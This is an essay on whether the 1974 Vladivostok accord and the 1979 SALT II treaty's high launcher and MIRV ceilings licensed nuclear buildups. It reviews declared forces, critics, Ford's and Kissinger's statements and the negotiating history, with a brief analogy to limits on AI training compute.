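# Whether high arms ceilings licensed buildups: the Vladivostok accord, SALT II and a ceiling on AI compute

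## What the 1974 and 1979 ceilings limited, and how many weapons each side already had

The Vladivostok accord was an understanding that President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, reached on November 23 and 24, 1974, to limit their countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It entitled each country to 2,400 strategic launchers, meaning long-range missiles and bombers. The accord became the framework for the SALT II treaty, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

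In some classes of weapon, the ceilings were well above what one or both countries had, and critics on the left and the right said that the two governments had licensed a buildup. Defenders answered that both forces would have grown further without the ceilings. Governments that tried to limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, might likewise find it easiest to agree on a figure above anything yet reached, and developers might then treat that figure as a goal.

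### Launchers, warheads and throw weight

A strategic launcher is one silo or mobile launcher for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), one submarine tube for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), or one heavy bomber, such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Tupolev-95. An ICBM is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. Official papers often call launchers "delivery vehicles." Each launcher counts as one, whatever its size and however many warheads it carries. Counting launchers was practical because each side had to check the other from a distance, and analysts can count silos in a satellite photograph but not the warheads inside a missile.

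That omission mattered more once missiles carried MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which are warheads that share one missile but each have their own target. If a country replaces a single-warhead missile in a silo with a ten-warhead one, its launcher count does not change. MIRVs also give an advantage to the side that shoots first, because one missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

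A missile's throw weight, the load it can carry towards its target, limits the number and size of its warheads. SALT II defines throw weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any devices for getting past defenses (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Soviet missiles generally had far more throw weight than American ones. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history, describes this as the main worry of James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Nixon and Ford. He feared that Soviet engineers would add MIRVs and better guidance to heavy missiles, and that a couple of hundred of these missiles could then destroy most American ICBMs in a surprise attack.

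### The unequal numbers of 1972

President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the first SALT agreements on May 26, 1972. One was a treaty limiting missile defenses, and the other was a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles that barred both sides from starting new fixed ICBM silos. The United States then had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including silos under construction, according to the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021). Both sides could still add submarine launch tubes, the United States going from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but they had to dismantle an older launcher for each tube they added.

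Because of that swap, adding the Soviet limits of 1,618 and 950 overstates the Soviet total. The Soviet Union had to retire one missile for every extra tube, which kept its total at about 2,360 missiles, against 1,710 for the United States. Both totals come from Ford's memoir, as excerpted in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*.

American negotiators accepted a deficit of about 650 missiles because the agreement did not limit heavy bombers, MIRVs, total warheads or accuracy, in all of which the United States led. The OSD Historical Office describes the higher Soviet numbers as compensation for the American lead in technology. The agreement fixed the Soviet lead in launchers for five years, but the American lead could shrink because Soviet engineers remained free to develop MIRVs and better guidance.

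Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who distrusted détente, built his case on this point. A *Baltimore Sun* editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes him as saying of a future permanent treaty, "Technology cannot substitute for numbers." He drafted an amendment asking the president to seek a treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Nixon administration backed it, and the Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 on September 11, 1972. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, collected Jackson's floor speeches in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). In some of them Jackson asked for equal numbers of launchers, while in others he wanted equal numbers with an allowance for throw weight, which was much harder to get from Moscow.

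In 1972 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, worked out negotiating positions in an interagency group called the Verification Panel. The panel put the American force at about 2,200 launchers and the Soviet force at about 2,500, counting bombers. The OSD Historical Office records three options for an equal ceiling: the American level, the Soviet level, or deep reductions to about 1,500. Kissinger doubted that the Soviets would cut to 2,200 while the United States cut nothing. He thought 2,500 would be the easiest figure to negotiate, but he was unsure that Congress would pay for an American buildup to meet it. So two years before Vladivostok, officials saw that an equal ceiling near the Soviet level would leave the United States room to add launchers, and that someone would have to decide whether to add them.

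### The limits of 1974 and 1979

Ford and Brezhnev settled on a ceiling of 2,400 launchers, 200 above the Verification Panel's estimate of the American force and 100 below its estimate of the Soviet one. The joint statement that the White House (1974) released on November 24 promised equal totals but gave no numbers. Ford announced the numbers on December 2, in the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974). Each side could have 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The new agreement would replace the Interim Agreement in October 1977 and run through 1985. The written terms, in the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* (1974), called for talks on further limits and possible reductions to begin no later than 1980–81.

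The Vladivostok accord did not limit throw weight or the number of warheads on each missile. Ford told reporters that the United States could build heavier missiles if its military wanted them. He also considered it a benefit that neither total included American nuclear forces based in Europe.

Turning the accord into a treaty took more than four years, partly because the two sides disagreed over cruise missiles (pilotless, self-propelled weapons that fly like aircraft) and the Soviet bomber known in the West as Backfire. In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed significantly lower ceilings. Soviet leaders rejected them as inconsistent with their understanding of Vladivostok, according to the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. They had come to treat the agreed upper limit as an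 entitlement.

SALT II kept 2,400 as its initial aggregate ceiling, the limit on all strategic launchers together. The ceiling would fall to 2,250 on January 1, 1981, with a year to finish dismantling the surplus. The treaty also set three nested sublimits. No more than 1,320 launchers could be either missiles with MIRVs or heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers. Of those, no more than 1,200 could be missiles with MIRVs, and of these no more than 820 could be ICBMs. The 1,320 limit was stricter than the one set in 1974 because it now included bombers. Within these limits, each country could choose its own mix.

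The treaty also limited what a single missile or bomber could carry. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. Each side could deploy one new type of ICBM, with up to ten warheads per missile, and an SLBM could carry up to fourteen. Bombers with long-range cruise missiles could carry an average of no more than 28 of those missiles each. No new or existing ICBM could exceed the throw weight of the heaviest one already deployed. But the treaty set no ceiling on a country's total warheads or total throw weight, and it expressly allowed modernization and replacement.

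Counting rules determined which launchers fell under which limit. Once either side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. The Soviet SS-19, for example, had been tested with both one warhead and several, so every SS-19 silo counted. The parties went further at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, and counted every ICBM silo there as MIRVed. Declared MIRV totals can therefore exceed the number of missiles that actually carried several warheads. The limits excluded the Backfire, which the Soviet government called a medium-range bomber. Brezhnev assured Carter that production would not exceed 30 a year.

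SALT II never took legal effect because the United States never ratified it. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it. Both governments still said they would keep to its terms as long as the other did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* traces this arrangement through repeated accusations of cheating until May 1986, when President Ronald Reagan announced that SALT limits would no longer govern American forces. Both sides largely complied, but Soviet launchers remained above the treaty's limit of 2,250.

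### What each side declared in June 1979

On the day they signed the treaty, the two governments exchanged declarations of how many weapons they had in each of its classes. The table compares these figures, from the copy held by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), with the limits. Headroom is the ceiling minus the number a country already had, so a minus sign means the country was over the limit.

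| Class | SALT II limit | United States | US headroom | Soviet Union | Soviet headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | no separate total | 1,054 | | 1,398 | |
| SLBM launchers | no separate total | 656 | | 950 | |
| Heavy bombers | no separate total | 573 | | 156 | |
| All strategic launchers | 2,400 | 2,283 | 117 | 2,504 | −104 |
| All strategic launchers, by end of 1981 | 2,250 | 2,283 | −33 | 2,504 | −254 |
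| MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | 1,049 | 271 | 752 | 568 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 154 | 752 | 448 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 270 | 608 | 212 |

The Soviet Union had no room to add launchers. It would have had to dismantle 104 to meet the first ceiling and 254 to meet the second. The United States could have added 117, about 5 percent, under the first ceiling, but it would have been 33 over once the ceiling dropped to 2,250. None of the 117 could have been new silos, because the treaty banned them. The American total also counts launchers in storage and mothballs, so its 573 bombers include airframes that were not ready to fly.

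The Soviet Union could go from 752 MIRVed missiles to 1,200, an increase of 60 percent, while reducing its launchers. It had 790 ICBM launchers and 806 submarine tubes outside the MIRV count, and could replace many of the older missiles with new ones. The United States could add 154 MIRVed missiles, or 15 percent. The limit on MIRVed ICBMs alone left room for 270 more, but the 496 MIRVed missiles the United States already had on submarines also counted toward the 1,200, so it could add all 270 only by giving up some of those.

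The parties had also agreed on figures for November 1, 1978. In the seven and a half months from then to the signing, the Soviet total of MIRVed missiles rose from 704 to 752, while the American total stayed at 1,046. At that rate, about 77 a year, the Soviet Union would have reached the ceiling of 1,200 in the spring of 1985, a few months before the treaty was due to expire. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but the ceiling seems to have left about as much room as the Soviet program would have used during the treaty's life, as one would expect if negotiators had fitted the ceiling around the program.

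### Three meanings of "licensed a buildup"

At the press conference on December 2, 1974, a reporter suggested to Ford that the pact let the nuclear buildup go ahead. "This does not permit an agreed build-up," Ford replied, saying that it put a cap on future ones. The disagreement was partly about words. A ceiling can license a buildup by permission, inducement or displacement, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another.

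Permission here means that the ceiling left room for growth a government had already planned. Aviation Week (1974) took this view within days of the accord, writing that it let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated." A White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library nearly concedes this for the American side by arguing that the accord would not make the United States spend more than it had planned. Ford, however, said that the ceilings cut into existing programs on both sides. Settling the question requires comparing the ceilings with American and Soviet procurement plans from before November 1974. Even a perfect match would show only that the ceiling did no good, because both sides would have built the same weapons without it.

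The more serious charge is inducement, meaning that the ceiling drew forces above the level they would otherwise have reached because planners treated the permitted maximum as a target. Critics could quote Ford himself. When a reporter asked whether he meant to stay below the ceiling or try to reach it, he said that he would stay below, but that "we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling," and that his budget would aim at it. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had warned him before the summit that the left would say the deal "requires us to keep building," according to a record of their conversation that is also in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

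Showing that a ceiling induced a buildup requires estimating the force a country would have built with no agreement and finding that the actual force was larger. It also requires evidence of how the ceiling caused the increase, such as a program that officials revived after the accord or a budget request that they defended by pointing to the unfilled allowance. A force that grows to its ceiling proves little, because it might have grown further without one. The defenders' case also depends on what would have been built without the accord, which can't be observed. Kissinger (1974), in *The Vladivostok Agreement*, asked readers to compare the numbers with the situation that would exist without the accord, and Ford said that the Soviet Union had plans, "we believe," to go substantially beyond 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Soviet records would be better evidence of those plans than American estimates.

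Displacement means that growth moved into whatever the negotiators had left uncounted, such as more warheads per missile, better accuracy, or bombers outside the definition. The Pentagon made something close to this argument in August 1972, when, according to the *Baltimore Sun* editorial, a spokesman said that the SALT agreements ruled out American superiority in numbers of missiles and that therefore "we are recommending technological superiority." This is the right kind of evidence because it ties a weapons decision to a limit, although officials asking for money may cite any convenient reason. Growth in an uncounted class does not show displacement unless the timing also fits. For MIRVs it fits badly, because the American Poseidon, a submarine missile with MIRVs, first flew in 1968, four years before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit any offensive missile.

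## The case that the ceilings licensed a buildup

Much of the early criticism of the Vladivostok accord came from Americans who thought its limits should have been lower, including supporters of arms control and conservatives who distrusted détente. Leon Sloss, a former deputy director of political-military affairs at the State Department, set out their arguments in *SALT Two* while the accord was still new. He was then a fellow in residence at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The monograph is catalogued under 1978, but it cites nothing later than November 28, 1974, and treats the 1976 election campaign as a future event.

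### Critics who wanted more arms control

George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, led the explosives work at Los Alamos in 1944 and later advised President Dwight Eisenhower on science. *Der Spiegel*'s *Salt II: the great illusion of disarmament* (1979) paraphrases him as saying that the Vladivostok accord could only be understood as protecting the arms race from the disarmament lobby for the next ten years. He objected to the accord's duration as well as its numbers, because officials could cite an agreement running to 1985 against anyone who proposed cuts before then.

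In early 1975 Congress took up a milder version of the complaint in its Resolution No. 20. According to *Der Spiegel*, the resolution expressed the conviction that the treaty had to lead to further limits and to reductions on both sides. By 1979 Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had gone further, threatening to reject any SALT proposal that did not fundamentally limit the arms race. Ratification needed 67 votes, so the Carter administration could not easily lose senators who normally favored arms control.

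At the Senate hearings that July, Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, worried about the continuing buildup the treaty permitted and said he did not believe reductions would be possible by 1985. McGovern wondered whether the administration would submit a list of weapons, including the MX missile, that it wanted in return for support. Both remarks come from a wire report in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, titled *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979).

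Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, made the fullest case for this view. In *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, Scoville (1977) pointed out that the Soviet Union had no MIRVed missiles in service in November 1974, yet the accord allowed it 1,320. The ceiling, he wrote, "only served as an authorization for them to continue their program." He described the 1972 agreement similarly. The Soviet Union had built about 1,600 ICBMs, apparently as many as it wanted, and about a year later signed a freeze at that level.

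Scoville blamed American policy for the size of the MIRV ceiling. The original rationale for MIRVs was that their many warheads could overwhelm a large missile defense if the Soviet Union built one. After the 1972 treaty on missile defenses removed that rationale, the Pentagon justified MIRVs as a bargaining chip that the United States could give up in exchange for a Soviet concession. But once the United States had deployed many MIRVs, no Soviet government would agree to go without them, and American negotiators had to accept a Soviet program as large as their own.

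Kissinger's briefing papers support Scoville on the origin of the MIRV limit. Kissinger wrote in *National Security Council Meeting* (1974) that the United States could not have accepted a much lower limit without endangering its Trident submarine program. In Sloss's table of American forces, the 550 Minuteman III missiles, the 496 Poseidons and 240 missiles on ten planned Trident submarines total 1,286, which is 34 below the limit. This is good evidence that the ceiling permitted a buildup that was already planned, but not that it caused one.

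Scoville cited nuclear testing as a case where a limit did speed up weapons work. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground tests above 150 kilotons, but only from March 31, 1976. The United States had carried out three tests above that size in the previous three years, and it carried out 15 in the 20 months before the ban was due to begin, a rise from about one a year to nine. But officials were hurrying to beat a deadline, and a ceiling on launchers doesn't give anyone the same reason to hurry.

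Scoville wanted governments to reverse the usual order by stopping a program first, waiting for the other side to respond, and only then negotiating a treaty to make the restraint permanent. His examples were President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests two months before the test ban of 1963, and President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the biological weapons program, which preceded the convention of 1972. Under this procedure, the ceiling would be set at the level already reached, leaving no room for a buildup.

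### Critics who feared Soviet superiority

After Vladivostok, Henry Jackson said that the ceiling of 2,400 was too high and urged Congress to send the agreement back for renegotiation, even though it gave him the equal numbers that his 1972 amendment had called for. Schlesinger complained to Ford on December 2, 1974, that Jackson had always argued for equal aggregates, "and you got that." But Jackson had also wanted lower force levels. He wrote to Nixon about the talks in January 1974, and in *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, Nixon replied that he shared the senator's hope for strategic equivalence at reduced levels of forces.

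Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, told senators that year that the main goal should next be to reduce the throw weight of fixed land-based missiles, because large missiles were the destabilizing ones. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) quotes this testimony to show that his hope was not fulfilled. SALT II froze the throw weight of the heaviest missiles but did not reduce it. By then Nitze was the best-known spokesman for the treaty's opponents. According to *Der Spiegel*'s summary, he argued that SALT II would help the Soviet Union gain a dangerous nuclear predominance, since in the early 1980s it would be able to carry out the attack on American silos that Schlesinger had feared.

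The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the licensing charge in terms very close to Scoville's, saying that the Soviet Union had used the SALT I agreements "as instruments for legitimizing the strategic buildup already initiated." Its main example was the SS-19. The 1972 agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light ICBMs to hold heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what counted as heavy. American negotiators proposed a dividing line of 70-odd cubic meters, the Soviet side refused, and the United States issued its own definition. In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing the SS-11 with the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger by volume. The example is fair, but the problem was the missing definition, and a lower ceiling on launchers would not have kept the SS-19 out of the silos that remained.

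Jake Garn, a Utah Republican who led the Senate opposition to SALT II, said in a televised debate that the pact legalized a new arms race. The Press also reports that he complained that Americans had heard in 1972 that SALT II would fix the faults of SALT I, and were now hearing that SALT III would fix those of SALT II. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance whether SALT II was an arms escalation treaty, and Vance answered, "No, it is not."

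Ronald Reagan used the same language while seeking the presidency. In September 1979 he called SALT II a "strategic arms buildup" under which the Soviet Union would add at least 3,000 warheads. In August 1980 he said he could not agree to a treaty which "legitimizes the continuation of a one-sided arms buildup." *4 Senators Challenge President on SALT II* (St. John 1982) prints these remarks above his promise as president, in May 1982, not to undercut existing strategic arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Four conservative senators wrote to him to protest the promise. If Reagan still thought the treaty mainly served a Soviet buildup, he had apparently decided that abandoning its limits would be worse.

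### A shared complaint about height

Sloss sorted critics of the Vladivostok accord into three schools. The first liked arms control agreements because they eased political tension, but doubted that this one curbed arms and worried about competition within the limits. The second doubted that such agreements improved relations at all. It expected the Soviet Union's larger missiles to give it an advantage, and thought the accord would encourage competition "because the limits are placed so high." The third rejected the usual models of an arms race and so doubted that the accord either curbed or stimulated competition. Critics in this school objected to the haste of the negotiation and to the administration's boasts.

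Sloss thought it significant that the three schools had some common ground for the first time. The first two agreed that the ceilings were too high, but they disagreed about whose buildup the ceilings licensed. Kistiakowsky and Muskie objected to the arms race as a whole, including American programs. Garn, Nitze and Reagan objected to the Soviet program, and several of them wanted the United States to build more. Scoville belongs with the first group but shared the second group's fear that Soviet MIRVs would threaten American silos.

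The weakest part of the conservative charge was that SALT II was "one-sided". David Linebaugh, a senior official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, defended the treaty in the *Los Angeles Times* by arguing that it was prohibitive for the Soviet Union, which had to give up 250 launchers, and permissive for the United States, which could modernize its missiles, submarines and bombers. He offered this as a reason to support the treaty, but it was also what McGovern and Muskie were complaining about.

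The alliance against high ceilings never gained much influence. McGovern won approval for a resolution in 1979, and the Federation of American Scientists credits him with noticing early that the treaty's supporters and critics were all saying they favored "real" arms control. Their reasons differed. Calling for deep cuts carried little risk for a conservative opponent, since Carter's officials were already testifying that Moscow had rejected them. Supporters of arms control had more to lose if the treaty failed. Sloss had predicted that they would settle for what they could get, and the federation's own director, Jeremy Stone, did roughly that. According to the federation's September 1979 newsletter, he answered the hawks in Senate testimony by calling SALT II "something for nothing", and in the same testimony criticized it from an arms control perspective.

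### From equal rights to a larger budget

Sloss reports one explanation of why a country would build up to a ceiling when it was free to stay below it. Critics argued that the ceiling of 2,400 was so high that the United States would have to build up to achieve "essential equivalence," the official term for a balance in which neither side was inferior. The ceiling would then give officials a reason for new programs, which it was meant to restrain.

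The argument begins with equal ceilings for both sides. In October 1974, Ford proposed 2,200 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles each. The Soviet government wanted 2,400 launchers for itself and 2,200 for the United States until 1985. At Vladivostok, Ford offered to accept an unequal total until the end of 1983 if the United States could have 200 more MIRVed missiles in the meantime. Brezhnev said he preferred a simple agreement on 2,400 and 1,320 for both. The United States therefore acquired a right to 200 launchers it had not originally asked for, because the Soviet Union wanted the higher figure and American politics required equality, a requirement Jackson had done more than anyone to establish.

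Both countries then had an equal right to the higher number, which left the United States with a shortfall. Sloss counted 2,147 American launchers, including 40 mothballed bombers, which put the United States 253 below the ceiling. He counted 2,548 Soviet launchers, which put the Soviet Union 148 above it. Once Ford had announced the limits, anyone could calculate the shortfall from newspaper reports.

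Critics often got the launcher numbers wrong. *Der Spiegel* wrote that 2,400 launchers was "far more than either possessed at the time." The Soviet Union already had more than that, and the United States would have needed about 12 percent more to reach it. The magazine also wrote that the United States had only 2,000 launchers in 1979 and so had yet to reach the later ceiling of 2,250, but the United States officially declared 2,283 that June. The figures probably differ because the treaty counted stored bombers and the magazine apparently did not. Scoville made a smaller error. He described the Soviet submarine force as growing from about 400 missiles to 950 under the 1972 agreement, but didn't mention the older launchers that the Soviet Union had to retire in exchange. The critics' case was sound for MIRVs, since the Soviet Union started with none and the United States was also below the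 limit.

A shortfall of 253 launchers would not have changed the outcome of a war, and Sloss thought that limits as much as 25 percent lower would have made little strategic difference. The shortfall mattered because a government with fewer weapons than a rival under the same ceiling might look weaker to allies, third countries and its own voters. This charge of inferiority is the third step in the argument.

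The last step in the argument is budget pressure. Sloss saw an asymmetry that favored the Soviet Union, which could reach the agreed total by cutting back, while the United States had to build up. The United States might therefore have to spend more to maintain parity, and face greater political opposition in doing so. He also noted that the United States could not raise its total before the late 1970s, and even then only by keeping old bombers and submarine missiles in service.

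The United States could also fall behind in throw weight. In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law journal article, Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads on its land-based missiles to 6,700 or more without breaking the accord. It could do this by putting all 1,320 of its permitted MIRVed missiles in silos, with five warheads on each. They argued that the United States would then face "decisive inferiority" unless it built larger missiles of its own or persuaded the Soviet Union to join in phasing out land-based missiles. Firmage and Henry preferred the phaseout. Although they deplored the pressure to build, they also recommended full development of the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine, two of the largest American programs. SALT II later ruled out their worst case by limiting MIRVed ICBMs to 820.

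Sloss only half accepted the parity argument. He attributed it to "some critics" and judged that the accord constrained American programs very little, if at all, which is closer to saying that it made no difference. He also doubted that either country had been planning to exceed 2,400. But his table of likely forces for 1986 put both countries at exactly 2,400. To reach that total for the United States, he dropped 54 old ICBMs and 182 obsolete or mothballed bombers, then added 240 Trident missiles and 249 B-1s. He labeled the figures "postulated," and the think-tank monograph they appeared in did not bind either government, but he still used the ceiling as his forecast.

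### What Ford and his advisers said in December 1974

The best evidence that officials treated the ceiling as a target comes from December 2, 1974. That morning, Ford met the National Security Council, his senior advisers on defense and foreign policy, for just under an hour. That evening, he announced the numbers at a press conference.

He was pleased with the accord, partly because the ceilings were below every intelligence projection of Soviet forces he had seen. Kissinger was impatient with the critics and said it made no difference whether the ceiling was 2,400 or 2,200, because each side could destroy the other many times over at any level. Schlesinger asked him not to make that argument in public, since the Pentagon was trying to get its budget passed. Ford then said that with the ceiling settled they would have to "fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level." Kissinger agreed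 and said that if Congress refused, "they are buying perceived inferiority."

In a few minutes the council had gone through most of the critics' argument. Kissinger thought the difference between 2,200 and 2,400 was militarily meaningless, but that falling short of the agreed level would still count as inferiority. The accord was not yet a treaty, and he thought Soviet leaders might abandon it if they came to believe that the United States had no chance of meeting its levels, so he opposed any cut to Schlesinger's budget within the executive branch. Schlesinger wanted $94.6 billion in outlays, and the White House budget office wanted about $93 billion. Ford said he would decide based on both "substance and perception."

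That evening a reporter asked whether the accord meant lower defense spending the next year. Ford said it did not, because the United States had an obligation to keep its forces up to 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles. He used the word "obligation" again moments later, when another reporter asked whether he would try to reach the ceiling. A third asked what reaching it would cost. According to the White House transcript, Ford mentioned the B-1 and the Trident submarine, said that annual spending on strategic forces would stay about the same apart from inflation, and accepted a figure of roughly $18 billion. When a reporter asked how long that would go on, Ford said it would continue until the two countries negotiated a reduction below 2,400 and 1,320.

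The accord contained no such obligation. Ford added it himself and attached a budget and a duration to it, so critics had good reason to quote him.

His words are weaker evidence that the ceiling added any weapons. The B-1 and Trident both predated the accord. Schlesinger attributed his higher budget request to inflation, and Kissinger remarked that all their earlier arguments for the defense program would still work. On this reading, the accord gave officials a new argument for plans they already had. The one hint that it did more came when Kissinger told the council that the United States had "200 extra launchers we can play with" and could go heavier on Trident if it wanted to. Schlesinger replied, "We shall," but gave no number, and nobody asked for one.

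"Keep up" may also have meant maintaining forces rather than building them up. Sloss observed that the working American bomber force had been shrinking for years while the missile force stayed level. If Congress was inclined to make cuts, as everyone at the meeting assumed, American forces might have fallen below 2,147 without an accord. A ceiling that officials treated as an obligation could then have kept the force larger than it would otherwise have been, even if the total never rose. The critics seldom made this argument, although it fits what Ford said better than the idea of a race to 2,400.

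General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said something similar within days. He told an audience of military communications specialists that the United States had to keep its strategic arsenal adequate "within the bounds of mutual agreed constraints." The Press's *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974) interprets this as support for a buildup within the Vladivostok limits, but Brown did not elaborate, and he may have meant only that the United States should replace aging equipment.

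Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, was more explicit about SALT II. He said in April 1979 that even with the treaty, the United States would need, and would be permitted, "to expand our strategic nuclear efforts above their present levels." The Heritage Foundation's excerpt from the speech shows that he meant developing, testing and deploying cruise missiles, Trident and the MX on the Pentagon's existing schedule.

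## The replies: the ceilings prevented a larger buildup, or changed little

When Harold Brown and Cyrus Vance announced the end of the SALT II negotiations on May 9, 1979, Brown said that without the treaty the United States would still need all the planned arms increases and that "many more would be needed as well." The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement also quotes Carter, who told a group of editors two days later that the treaty was the best deal his negotiators could get. Ford and Kissinger had defended the Vladivostok accord in much the same way, and Paul Warnke, Carter's first chief arms negotiator, shared Brown's view. These officials compared the ceilings with having no agreement, while most critics compared them with lower ceilings. Other observers doubted that the numbers had much effect on what either country built.

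### What the defenders claimed

A government deciding which weapons to build has to guess what its rival will have years later, and it may prepare for the highest number it can imagine. Kissinger argued to the National Security Council on December 2, 1974, that a fixed total would let each side plan against a more accurate estimate. In September the CIA director, William Colby, had shown the council two projections of Soviet forces. In the higher one, the Soviet Union let the Interim Agreement lapse in 1977 and built at its fastest past rates. In the other, it kept to the agreement's launcher limits indefinitely. If both sides obeyed a ceiling, American planners could discard the higher projection. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Colby added that the Soviet military tended to give its leaders "worst case" analyses of American strengths,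 so a ceiling might have calmed planners in Moscow too.

Sloss accepted this argument only for the number of launchers. He wrote that the worst cases most people could foresee involved accuracy, antisubmarine warfare and the number of warheads on each missile, none of which the accord limited. Kissinger told Brezhnev that the United States would count a missile as MIRVed whether it carried three warheads or 23. With three warheads each, 1,320 missiles would carry 3,960 warheads, and with six, 7,920. An American planner could therefore be sure of the number of missiles and still have to prepare for a very wide range of threats.

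The defenders also pointed out that the Soviet Union had to make cuts, which Kissinger put at about 5 percent of its strategic forces. Senator Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, made a similar case for SALT II in an article in FAS's *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*, noting that the United States would lose nothing from its active force. This argument is the clearest reply to the charge that the ceilings merely gave permission to build, because a ceiling can leave room for one country and still force the other to dismantle weapons.

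Kissinger prized equality above the accord's other achievements. Soviet negotiators had long wanted compensation for British and French nuclear forces, and for American aircraft in Europe and on carriers that could reach Soviet territory. Kissinger conceded in his briefing paper that they "had something of a point." Britain's submarine missiles arguably should have counted, since the United States had supplied them, and American officials had admitted that overseas bases made the submarines stationed there at least 50 percent more effective. Equal totals that left all this out were a real gain for Washington. In return, Ford promised to stop using the Spanish port of Rota as a base for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983, and the accord apparently left out the Soviet Backfire bomber as well.

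The last argument was that a cap had to come before reductions. Kissinger told the council that while both forces were growing, the two sides had no agreed base from which to cut. Schlesinger foresaw the objection that the accord would reduce the incentive for cuts until 1980. Officials who called the cap a first step were in no hurry to move on to reductions. Kissinger advised his colleagues not to sound "too anxious on reductions," partly because they first had to defend their own budget.

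Kissinger's claim about money is harder to accept. He said publicly that without the accord the United States would have to spend considerably more on strategic weapons. But in the Cabinet Room he predicted that if the administration had held out for a lower figure, it would have ended up with "no programs and no agreement," because Congress would not pay for a buildup. If his private forecast was right, Congress would not have funded the extra weapons even if they were needed, so the accord can't have prevented much of an American buildup, though it may have prevented a larger Soviet one.

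### How the two sides reached 2,400

*Meeting of the National Security Council* (Kissinger, 1974) lists "nominal parity," meaning equal numerical limits on both sides, as one of the options for the October talks. The difficulty was where to set the limits. Another briefing paper from that autumn, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, warned that Moscow would reject any proposal that cut deeply into Soviet programs and left American ones alone. Washington could not accept a freeze near its existing level while Soviet forces grew.

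Ford's October proposal would have limited each side to 2,200 launchers, banned MIRVs on heavy missiles, restricted the range of missiles carried by aircraft and slowed the deployment of new weapons. Brezhnev answered in the Kremlin on October 26 with his unequal totals, under which the United States would gain the right to 2,400 launchers only at the end of 1985. He also wanted to limit each side to ten new missile submarines.

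Brezhnev was frank about why he insisted on 2,400. At any lower figure, he told Kissinger, he would have to "scrap a certain number of our land-based missiles." According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974), he had come close to making the critics' case himself a few hours earlier. He said other countries would notice that the old agreement had given way to one "with higher ceilings" and would conclude that the superpowers had closed their eyes to their obligations. He had a motive for belittling the missile talks, because he was then promoting a pact in which each superpower would help the other against nuclear attack, but he still knew how the higher ceiling would look to other countries.

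At Vladivostok on November 23, the dispute was mostly about the last 200 American launchers. Ford now offered to postpone them until the end of 1983 in return for a temporary American lead in MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev suggested a formal ceiling of 2,400 for both sides if Ford would sign a letter promising not to build the last 200 before the end of 1985. Kissinger refused. He said a letter might not bind the next president and would be politically dangerous if Congress didn't know about it.

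The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that afternoon shows that the Americans saw little military value in those launchers. Kissinger said that "our last 200 would not be very good systems" and that he would personally prefer unequal totals for the whole period. Ford agreed on substance but said he could not win support at home for an unequal agreement. When Brezhnev asked how the United States could reach 2,400 without new silos, Kissinger said it would keep some old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines.

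After a break, Brezhnev proposed the equal totals that became the accord, which each side could reach at any time after 1977. He said both governments could easily explain such an agreement to their people. The lower limit in each category rose to match the higher one, so the United States no longer had to wait for its extra 200 launchers and the Soviet Union no longer had to accept 200 fewer MIRVed missiles.

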